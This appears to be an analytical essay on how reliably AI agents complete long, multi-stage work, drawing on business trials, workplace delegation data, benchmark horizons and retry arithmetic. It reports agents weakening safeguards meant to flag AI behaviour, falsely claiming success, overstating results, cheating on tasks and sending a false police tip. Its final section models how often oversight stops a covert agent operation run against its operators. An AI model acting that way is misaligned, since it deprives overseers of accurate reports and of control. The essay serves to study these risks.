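The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800. The agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, the agent announced that it would end discounts, but within days it was offering them again.

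On 31 March, the agent described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. Its replies became irritable when a real employee corrected it. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees replied that a language model couldn't do that, it tried to contact the company's security team. It then noticed that the date was 1 April. Its notes describe a meeting, which never took place, where security staff explained that someone had made it believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. After giving this explanation, the agent went back to running the shop normally.

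Anthropic couldn't explain why the episode began or how the agent recovered. The agent returned to useful work by adopting a second false belief that explained away the first, so its beliefs were still wrong by the definition of error used so far.

Newer Claude models did better in a second phase of the trial, which Anthropic described in December 2025. The agent now ran shops in San Francisco, New York and London, and rarely lost money over a week. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to procedures, such as making the agent look up prices and delivery times before quoting them to a customer. A second agent, which acted as chief executive and was meant to keep the first one disciplined, helped much less. Both were Claude models, so they may have shared blind spots. The models and the procedures changed together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed.

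An agent that runs a business for months should also get better with practice. The research group Epoch AI tested this with part of the card game Earthborne Rangers that takes people two to four hours to play. Models played it 10 or 30 times, were encouraged to take notes and learn from their mistakes, and knew that only the last fifth of their games would count. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no improvement over 30 games and stayed far below the expert human score of 20 out of 21. If agents in a real business learn as little from experience, they'll keep making the same mistakes until someone changes their instructions.

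### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) contains the most detailed published figures on agents doing ordinary work inside a company. It gives the share of tasks that coding agents completed without human intervention after OpenAI's researchers assigned them, grouped by how long each task would take a person.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
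|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rate depends heavily on the type of work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), between August and mid-October agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. The success rate for monitoring may be high partly because many training runs have no problems, and an agent that reports nothing on those runs has done the job.

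These success rates are estimates, because most such tasks have no automatic test. In an earlier report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), an AI agent read the records of each session, looked for evidence of the outcome, and classified the task. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could bias the rate in either direction. Tasks that end without clear evidence may be unusually likely to have failed, or the researcher may have used their results elsewhere.

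The September figures also counted tasks that succeeded with human help. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. OpenAI changed its method for the November report, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. In September, OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern" able to do tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but that claim concerns work under human direction. In October, agents working without intervention still failed at about two thirds of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

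A researcher may intervene even when the agent has made no error, for example to add a requirement or because a new result has made the task pointless. The 54% of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents didn't complete alone therefore includes some that they might have finished.

The larger problem is that researchers choose what to delegate, and OpenAI warns that their choices may have changed. If a fifth of the tasks were monitoring jobs with a 79% success rate and the rest were coding jobs with a 25% success rate, the overall rate would be 36%. If monitoring grew to three fifths of the tasks, the overall rate would rise to 57% even if the agents did not improve. OpenAI's September report found notable growth in the use of agents for monitoring and technical help between January and August. But it also found that researchers were delegating longer and more complex tasks, which would hide some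 of the agents' improvement.

Agents now do much of this work with little supervision. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. A researcher who watched them for a full eight-hour day could give each hour of agent work about ten minutes.

An agent that completes its task can also cause damage that the requester never sees. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. Task completion rates don't measure such side effects.

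### Holding agents to an employee's standard

Epoch AI tested agents on the kinds of work its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The tasks require an agent to gather context and use tools, and a rubric lists what a human employee's work would have to include. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the rubric on average.

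A reviewer would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it, so the 65% figure is not the share of tasks the models completed. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work that required judgment. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others in November, and none met the standard for employees.

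Hong and colleagues describe an early mistake that carried through to the conclusion. GPT-6 Astra was running a small experiment on other AI models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. The data could have revealed the mistake, but the agent had a plausible explanation for the failures and no reason to check its own settings.

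These tests also change as models improve. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing solved tasks keeps the scores low, so the scores are more useful for identifying what agents still can't do than for estimating how much of Epoch AI's work agents could take over.

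Research that aims to discover something new is even harder to leave to an agent. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, October 2026) describes an attempt to have models invent a training method as good as a recent human method that they hadn't seen. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but didn't fully match it.

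The models' reports overstated their results. Inventing a method is hard enough that a model can fail without compounding errors, but an overstated report can start a new chain of errors if another agent or a hurried person builds on the result without rerunning the experiments. The same risk appeared on simpler tasks, where agents falsely claimed success in about a quarter of the recorded failures.

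### How long an error can go unnoticed

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic detected and reported it two months later, a delay that the police called "unacceptable", and disclosed the case in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. An error like this can go unnoticed until somebody reads the agent's records or the recipient complains.

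An error can come to light much faster when many people check the work. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and other work that depended on it, according to The Rundown AI. It revised fourteen more manuscripts the same day. The results were public and had a precise standard of correctness, neither of which was true of the tip to the police.

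### Do workplace data contradict the benchmarks?

METR's best 50% horizon for public models was 27 hours in November. That same autumn, OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that figures like OpenAI's, along with similar data from Google, show that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do.

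Naam estimates a benchmark horizon for each model by converting its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, into an equivalent METR horizon. At 80% success, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's workplace data for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the strongest models available on 1 September, the converted horizon is 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies a workplace horizon of about 12 minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's workplace horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict.

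Naam's essay also records three objections, one of which is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be the wrong measure. This is a good reason to doubt the 133-fold figure, but the gap is still large. METR measured a horizon of up to 27 hours at 50% success, and the usual curves put the matching 80% horizon at four to nine hours, which is 20 to 45 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. This matters most for the 133-fold figure, which compares the best model from any company with the agents OpenAI's researchers used. It can't explain the 33-fold gap, which Naam calculated for matching models. Anthropic has published less comparable data. It estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August. "Led" here means completing most of a task from a broad request under human supervision, so the figure can't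 be converted into a success rate for tasks of a given length. Epoch AI's tests give some reason to doubt that Anthropic's models are an exception, since Fable 5.2 fell short of the employee standard, as the other models did.

The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. METR removes faulty tasks from its suite, but an office has no such filter. A researcher may ask for an experiment that can't work, or give an agent a job without access to the files it needs. If 15% of the tasks agents receive are impossible, they need to complete 94% of the others to reach an 80% success rate overall, and 59% to reach 50%. If more than 20% are impossible, agents can't reach 80% at any task length, however capable they are.

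Impossible tasks could also explain why the 80% horizon grows so slowly. Fitting METR's type of curve to the four success rates in OpenAI's table gives a rough 50% horizon of 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. That is a doubling about every five months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months. The 80% horizon on the same curves rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, close to Naam's estimate of 12. These figures are extrapolated from two bands of tasks, and changes in what researchers delegate also affect them, but they suggest that much of the apparent stagnation comes from Naam's choice of the 80% level.

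The objection doesn't fully excuse the agents. A good employee given an impossible task finds out that it's impossible and says so. An agent that did the same would be doing its job well, but whether that counts as a success depends on how the company classifies it.

Another possible explanation is that the two measurements define a "human hour" differently. METR times people who are new to the task, and on METR's own code newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, its 50% horizon of 2 hours 15 minutes would correspond to between 11 and 40 hours for a newcomer, a range that includes METR's 27 hours. One comparison on one organisation's code is weak evidence for a conversion rate, but it shows that both sets of figures could be right.

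Naam is therefore right that a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean an employer can hand over three days of an employee's work and expect an agent to complete it successfully half the time. METR itself has warned against that reading. The title's stronger claim, that the charts are wrong, doesn't follow from these data. Showing that would require tasks that appear in both settings, with times from the same people and the same rules for success.

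### Why longer jobs fail more often

OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of tasks in the shorter band and 35% in the longer one. If the longer tasks took twice as long and the chance of failure per hour were constant, the second figure would be 21%. In March, success also fell more slowly with length than a constant chance of failure would predict, to 13% instead of 5%. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce this result, as it can in METR's data. Researchers may also choose the longest tasks they delegate with particular care, because a failure would waste more time.

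Even the remaining decline has several possible causes. Longer jobs may contain harder decisions, which an agent without the necessary skill would get wrong even if they came first. Longer jobs may also have vaguer goals, because people who ask for a day's work rarely write down everything they want. Epoch AI's results suggest that this matters, since models did worse on open-ended tasks. Finally, errors may build up, as they did when GPT-6 Astra mistook its own token limit for a discovery. Researchers can't distinguish these causes if they record only the length of a task and whether it succeeded.

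Project Vend shows how easy it is to confuse repeated errors with compounding ones. Anthropic suspected that the agent gave so many discounts because its training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests. If so, the losses grew because the agent kept making the same mistake, even though no discount made the next one more likely. The 1 April episode looks more like compounding, because the agent defended an invented conversation and then made further false claims. Both problems lowered the shop's profits, and its accounts alone wouldn't be enough to tell which kind of error was responsible.

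METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5 and had them spend eight hours speeding up a training script. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Because everyone had the same task, the difference couldn't come from a change in what they chose to delegate. But the pilot measured people and models working together, so it doesn't show how an agent would do alone.

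Companies could use the work they already delegate to learn whether corrections become more frequent as a run goes on. To do this, researchers could record when they intervene and whether they are fixing an error, clarifying the goal or changing their minds.

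## What the measurements imply for long unsupervised operations

An unsupervised operation is a stretch of agent work during which no person reviews or corrects the steps. METR warns that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can act by itself. In November 2026 the best public models had 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours, but this doesn't show that such a model can be left alone for about a day.

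An agent can also run for a month on short tasks alone. Suppose it answers 1,000 separate customer requests that would each take a person ten minutes. Under METR's definition, this is a ten-minute task done 1,000 times. If a 27-hour horizon applied to such requests, the exponential, log-logistic and Weibull curves would predict about 4, 17 and 32 failures, respectively. A failure on one request would not affect the others.

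A month of work is much more fragile when each part builds on the one before, because one uncorrected failure can spoil everything after it.

### Twenty stages in a row

Take an operation that would keep a person busy for 160 hours, or four working weeks, such as moving a company's records to a new system. Divide it into 20 stages of 8 human-hours, each of which needs the previous one to be right. With a 27-hour horizon and a constant hazard rate, the agent completes a stage with probability

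p = 2^(−8/27) ≈ 81%

If the agent gets one try at each stage, its chance of completing all 20 is p²⁰, or about 2%. Its chance on a single 160-hour task is the same, because dividing the work makes no difference when the hazard is constant and nothing happens between stages.

Now suppose a test at the end of each stage always recognises a failure, and the agent can try each stage up to three times, starting each time from the approved result of the previous stage. A stage then fails only when all three tries fail, which has probability q³, or about 0.6%, where q = 1 − p is the chance that one try fails. The operation succeeds 88% of the time. It needs about 24 tries in total instead of 20, so most of the gain comes from the test rather than from extra work.

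Suppose instead that the test misses a fifth of failures and lets the faulty work through to the next stage. Only four failures in five then lead to another try, and the chance that a stage ends correctly is

p × (1 + 0.8q + (0.8q)²) ≈ 95%

Over 20 stages, that gives a 38% chance of a correct result. The operation would still finish with every stage approved 94% of the time, but only 41% of those results would be correct. With a perfect test, a failing operation would stop, and its owner would know where it went wrong.

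Assuming that a fifth of failures go undetected is not pessimistic if the only test is the agent's own report. Agents falsely claimed success at some point in about a quarter of failed Terminal-Bench runs.

The size of the stages also matters. The table divides the same 160 hours in four ways.

| Division of the work | One try per stage | Three tries, perfect test | Three tries, test misses a fifth of failures |
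|---|---|---|---|
| 1 stage of 160 hours | 2% | 5% | 4% |
| 4 stages of 40 hours | 2% | 29% | 16% |
| 20 stages of 8 hours | 2% | 88% | 38% |
| 160 stages of 1 hour | 2% | 99.7% | 44% |

Shorter stages make retries more effective, because each failure wastes less work and three failures in a row become rare. They don't help with failures that the test misses, so success in the last column can't rise above about 44%, however short the stages are. A second test that also misses a fifth of failures, independently of the first, would raise the figure for 20 stages from 38% to 74%. If both tests miss the same failures, the second adds nothing.

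These figures use the constant-hazard curve, which is the most favourable of the three for 8-hour stages. On the Weibull and log-logistic curves, the agent completes such a stage 72% or 73% of the time. With up to three tries at each stage and a perfect test, the whole operation then succeeds between 63% and 66% of the time.

Someone also has to divide the work correctly. If the plan leaves out a stage or describes one wrongly, every stage can pass its test and the operation can still fail. If plans were right four times in five, the 88% would fall to 70%.

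### When retries fail together

The calculation assumes that repeated tries at the same task are independent, but METR's results for GPT-5 suggest they are not. The model always solved about a third of the tasks near its time horizon and never solved another third. If it solved the rest half the time, about two thirds of its failures came from tasks it never solved.

Suppose some of the 20 stages are impossible for the agent, and the average success rate on a first try is still 81%. If impossible stages account for a tenth of first-try failures, three tries with a perfect test give the operation a 62% chance of success. If they account for half, the chance is 14%, and further tries would barely raise it. If they account for two thirds, as GPT-5's results imply, the chance is 7%.

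The 7% figure may be too low. METR's finding concerns tasks near the horizon, whereas an 8-hour stage is well below a 27-hour horizon, and the agent may eventually complete a task that it failed in every test run. Still, the difference between 88% and 7% comes entirely from one assumption, which measuring a time horizon doesn't test.

A good test is useful even when retries don't work, because it shows which stages the agent can't do. If half of first-try failures come from such stages, an operation has about two of them on average. A person could do those two in about 15 hours and leave the rest to the agent. The operation would no longer be unsupervised, but it would take a tenth of the human time.

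### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took this approach to its extreme by making every stage a single step. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take at least 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Models that attempt the whole puzzle alone tend to succeed with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) and fail beyond that.

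Each call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, produced one move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy that solves the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, and a program passed both to the next call. No call received the full history, so the prompt did not grow or fill with earlier mistakes. The error rate per move stayed about the same for puzzles of different sizes, whereas in the running-total experiments it rose during a run.

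The model still got roughly one move in 1,000 wrong, so a single chain of calls would almost certainly have failed within the first several thousand moves. The program therefore asked for at least three replies per move and accepted one only when it was three votes ahead of every other answer. If a reply is right with probability p, and only one wrong answer competes with it, then

chance of accepting the right move = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

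where k is the required lead. With p at 99.9% and k at 3, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a billion, which leaves a 0.1% chance of any mistake in a million moves. If the model were wrong 1% of the time, a lead of three would give only a 34% chance of a perfect run, and a lead of four would give 99%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so the total cost grows only slightly faster than the length of the task.

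The program also threw away any reply longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since such replies were often muddled. This barely changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two replies were both wrong, where voting is weakest. One move still took 18 rounds to settle, but the system solved the puzzle without an error.

Voting replaced an external test here, which makes the method attractive for work where no test exists. It relied on several conditions that long operations rarely meet:

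- The prompt supplied a correct strategy, so the model only had to carry it out.
- A few lines of text described everything the next call needed to know.
- Each move had one right answer, so a program could count identical replies.
- The right answer was more likely than any wrong one, and the errors of separate calls were nearly independent.
- A wrong reply had no effect on anything, because the program made a move only after the vote.

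The fourth condition is the hardest to guarantee. Voting removes occasional slips, but if a model misreads an instruction the same way each time, the wrong answer wins the vote, and a larger k makes that more likely.

Having each call produce only one move was also essential to keeping the cost down. If a call produced 50 moves, votes would have to match on the whole sequence, and the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call. Meyerson and colleagues say they don't know which important problems can be divided into such small steps. They report promising early results from agents that divide a problem themselves by voting on how to do it, but only for multiplying large numbers.

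### Going back to a saved state

In the puzzle, the model could simply try again after a rejected reply because the reply had changed nothing. An agent that edits files has to restore them first. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen et al., 2026) describes software that does this. Whenever the model makes a decision, the software saves the prompt and the contents of the agent's working folder. An agent that decides it is stuck can choose a save point and write a note on what it has learned. The software then restores the prompt and files, adds the note, and lets the agent continue from there.

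The researchers' main test was MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering assignments with 5 to 12 requirements each. Each time the agent submits its work, a program reports the first unmet requirement. A run fails if the program reports the same requirement five times in a row. GPT-5.4 completed 62% of the assignments when it simply kept going and 88% with AgentRewind. The researchers also took 50 failed runs and continued each from the same point with and without AgentRewind. Of these, 30% succeeded with it and 8% without it.

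In one assignment, GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a library for reading astronomical images while leaving six deliberately damaged image files unchanged. The agent ran a tool with the wrong setting, and the tool replaced the damaged files with valid ones. When the agent kept going, it made new damaged files, but they didn't match the originals. When it started over after each failure, it recovered the files but lost its repairs to the library, and it never met all the requirements in 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, it returned to the moment before it ran the tool, kept the repairs, chose the right setting and finished.

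Restoring only part of the state can be worse than restoring nothing. When the software restored the prompt but not the files, success fell to 44%, presumably because the prompt described a folder that had since changed. Restoring the files but not the prompt gave 66%, and restoring both but not the agent's note gave 51%.

These gains are close to a best case. The program that reported errors to the agent also scored the result, so the agent had a nearly perfect test. The assignments also include many operations that ordinary tools can't reverse, which favours a method that can reverse them. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, success rose from 79% to 83%, which is four more tasks out of 89 and could be chance.

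AgentRewind restores only files. It can't take back an email or a payment, and a restored agent may send either again. Ordinary software guards against this by attaching a key to each request, a code that lets the receiving service ignore a second copy. Wang and colleagues explain that this can fail with agents because the model writes the request afresh each time. If the key comes from the request's wording, a small change in wording produces a different key, and the service treats the second payment as new.

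AgentRewind doesn't rerun the steps before the save point, so it can't repeat their effects. The risk comes from the steps after the save point, which the software discards even though any payments among them have already gone out. The agent's own note is then its only reminder of those payments. If the agent tried to pay again, a key based on the invoice number would still match the first payment's key. A list of payments that the harness never rewinds would also help if the agent checks it.

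### What decides the outcome

Two operations of the same length can have very different chances of success. Converting a large program to another language takes a long time, but if the original program is available, the agent can test each part well against it. The agent can then work for weeks with retries and little supervision. A market report that takes as long has no such test, so retries would only produce more drafts for someone to judge.

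A test has to measure the right thing, because an agent that keeps trying until its work passes will sometimes produce work that passes for the wrong reason. The agent may also cheat deliberately, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on some of METR's tasks.

Irreversible steps need a separate calculation because a retry can't undo them. In Anthropic's classification of its customers' tool calls, 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an operation of 10,000 actions would contain about 80. If the agent has a 1% chance of getting each one wrong, it has a 45% chance of making no irreversible mistake. If the error rate is 0.1%, that chance rises to 92%. A person could approve all 80 in advance in little time, as long as the harness can identify them.

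Silent errors do the most damage in operations that run indefinitely. Suppose an agent running a company's records makes one silent error a week. If people find each error after two months, about as long as Anthropic took to detect the false tip to the Philadelphia police, roughly nine errors are present at any time. If they find each one within a day, there are usually none. Finding errors faster therefore helps as much as making fewer, and it may be easier.

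The number of attempts that have to succeed also matters. In the search for a mathematical proof, one success is enough, because a proof checker can pick it out from any number of failures. If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts succeeds about 87% of the time. A company that runs payroll for 100 clients needs every client's payroll to be correct. If the agent handles each client correctly 99% of the time and errors are independent, all 100 are correct only about 37% of the time.

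### The wait for a month-long task

Longer horizons would change all of these figures. Kinniment and colleagues found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Going from 27 to 160 hours takes about 2.6 doublings, so at that rate an agent would have a 50% chance of completing a four-week task after about nine months, in August 2027. Higher success rates would take longer to reach, and how much longer depends on the survival curve.

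In January, METR (2026) also gave slower estimates of 131 days (4.3 months) for models since 2023 and 196 days (6.5 months) for the period since 2019. The table shows the wait from November 2026 at each rate. Where it shows a range, the shorter wait comes from the constant-hazard curve and the longer one from the Weibull curve.

| Chance of success on a 160-hour task | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 6.5 months |
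|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 months | 11 months | 17 months |
| 80% | 15 to 19 months | 18 to 23 months | 27 to 34 months |
| 99% | 31 to 46 months | 37 to 55 months | 56 to 82 months |

At the fastest rate, 80% reliability arrives 6 to 10 months after 50%, and 99% arrives 22 to 37 months after 50%, between mid-2029 and autumn 2030. At the slowest rate and on the least favourable curve, 99% is nearly seven years away.

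The starting point is uncertain. At the fastest rate, the 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler considered possible would move each date about four months earlier or later. The pace may also change, since Nguyen and Fithian found that equal multiples of human time aren't always equally hard to achieve. Their data can't show whether the step from 27 to 160 hours is easy or hard, and METR would have to pay people for four-week attempts to measure it.

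The trend also comes from tasks that a program can score, and Newsroom America says the central question is how far progress on them carries over to work where success is harder to measure. The workplace figures suggest a longer wait for a 160-hour horizon. A curve fitted to OpenAI's published success rates put its agents' 50% horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes in October, doubling every five months. From there, 160 hours is about 30 months away instead of nine. Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing, which would make the wait even longer.

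But forecasts can also underestimate progress, and by March 2026 Cotra thought the January forecast looked much too conservative. The doubling time has shortened from seven months to less than four. Better surrounding software can also let an unchanged model complete longer tasks, and Chen and colleagues conclude that this software is often the limiting factor. AgentRewind, for example, raised GPT-5.4's success on MettleBench by 26 points.

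### Does compounding limit harmful operations?

The same arithmetic applies to harmful operations, such as a criminal's agent carrying out a long break-in or an agent acting for weeks against its operators' wishes. It supports two opposite conclusions about them.

On the reassuring reading, compounding errors limit harmful operations too, because an agent pursuing a harmful plan makes mistakes like any other. With a 27-hour horizon, one attempt at a four-week task succeeds between 2% and 19% of the time, depending on the curve, and real operations are messier than METR's tasks. A covert operation also loses much of the help that makes ordinary long operations work. The agent can't ask people to review its steps, and if someone notices the operation and shuts it down, the agent can't simply go back to a save point.

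The staged calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose the agent has a perfect test and three tries at each of the 20 stages, but each failed try carries a one-in-five risk that somebody notices and stops the operation. Success then falls from 88% to 38%, the same as with a test that misses a fifth of failures. If somebody notices half of the failed tries, it falls to 11%. People who oversee agents can therefore stop most long operations by catching a moderate share of the failures, as long as they respond before the agent tries again.

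The worrying reading is that compounding errors already do little to limit some harmful operations and are limiting the rest less over time. Some harmful steps are easy to check, since a stolen password either works or doesn't. A criminal directing the agents can divide the work, take over where they get stuck, and run hundreds of attempts in the hope that one succeeds. Errors may then matter little to the criminal, even though failed attempts still harm the victims.

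Horizon growth improves the odds on these staged operations sooner than on single long tasks. One doubling, to 54 hours, would raise the chance of completing the 20 stages, with three tries at each, from 88% to 98% if nobody notices the failures, and from 38% to 65% if somebody notices a fifth of them. At a horizon of 160 hours, when the agent would have only an even chance of completing the operation in one go, the figures would be 99.9% and 87%.

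The worrying reading is stronger where steps give clear feedback and failed attempts carry no penalty. The reassuring reading is stronger for operations that need secrecy and judgement over many weeks and allow only one chance. But it is weaker than a month-long success rate of 2% suggests, because that figure assumes no tests and no retries. Organisations that rely on agents' errors as a safeguard would need to recheck the calculation every few months. They would also need to know how often failures go unnoticed and how often a second try fails for the same reason as the first, which a time horizon doesn't measure.
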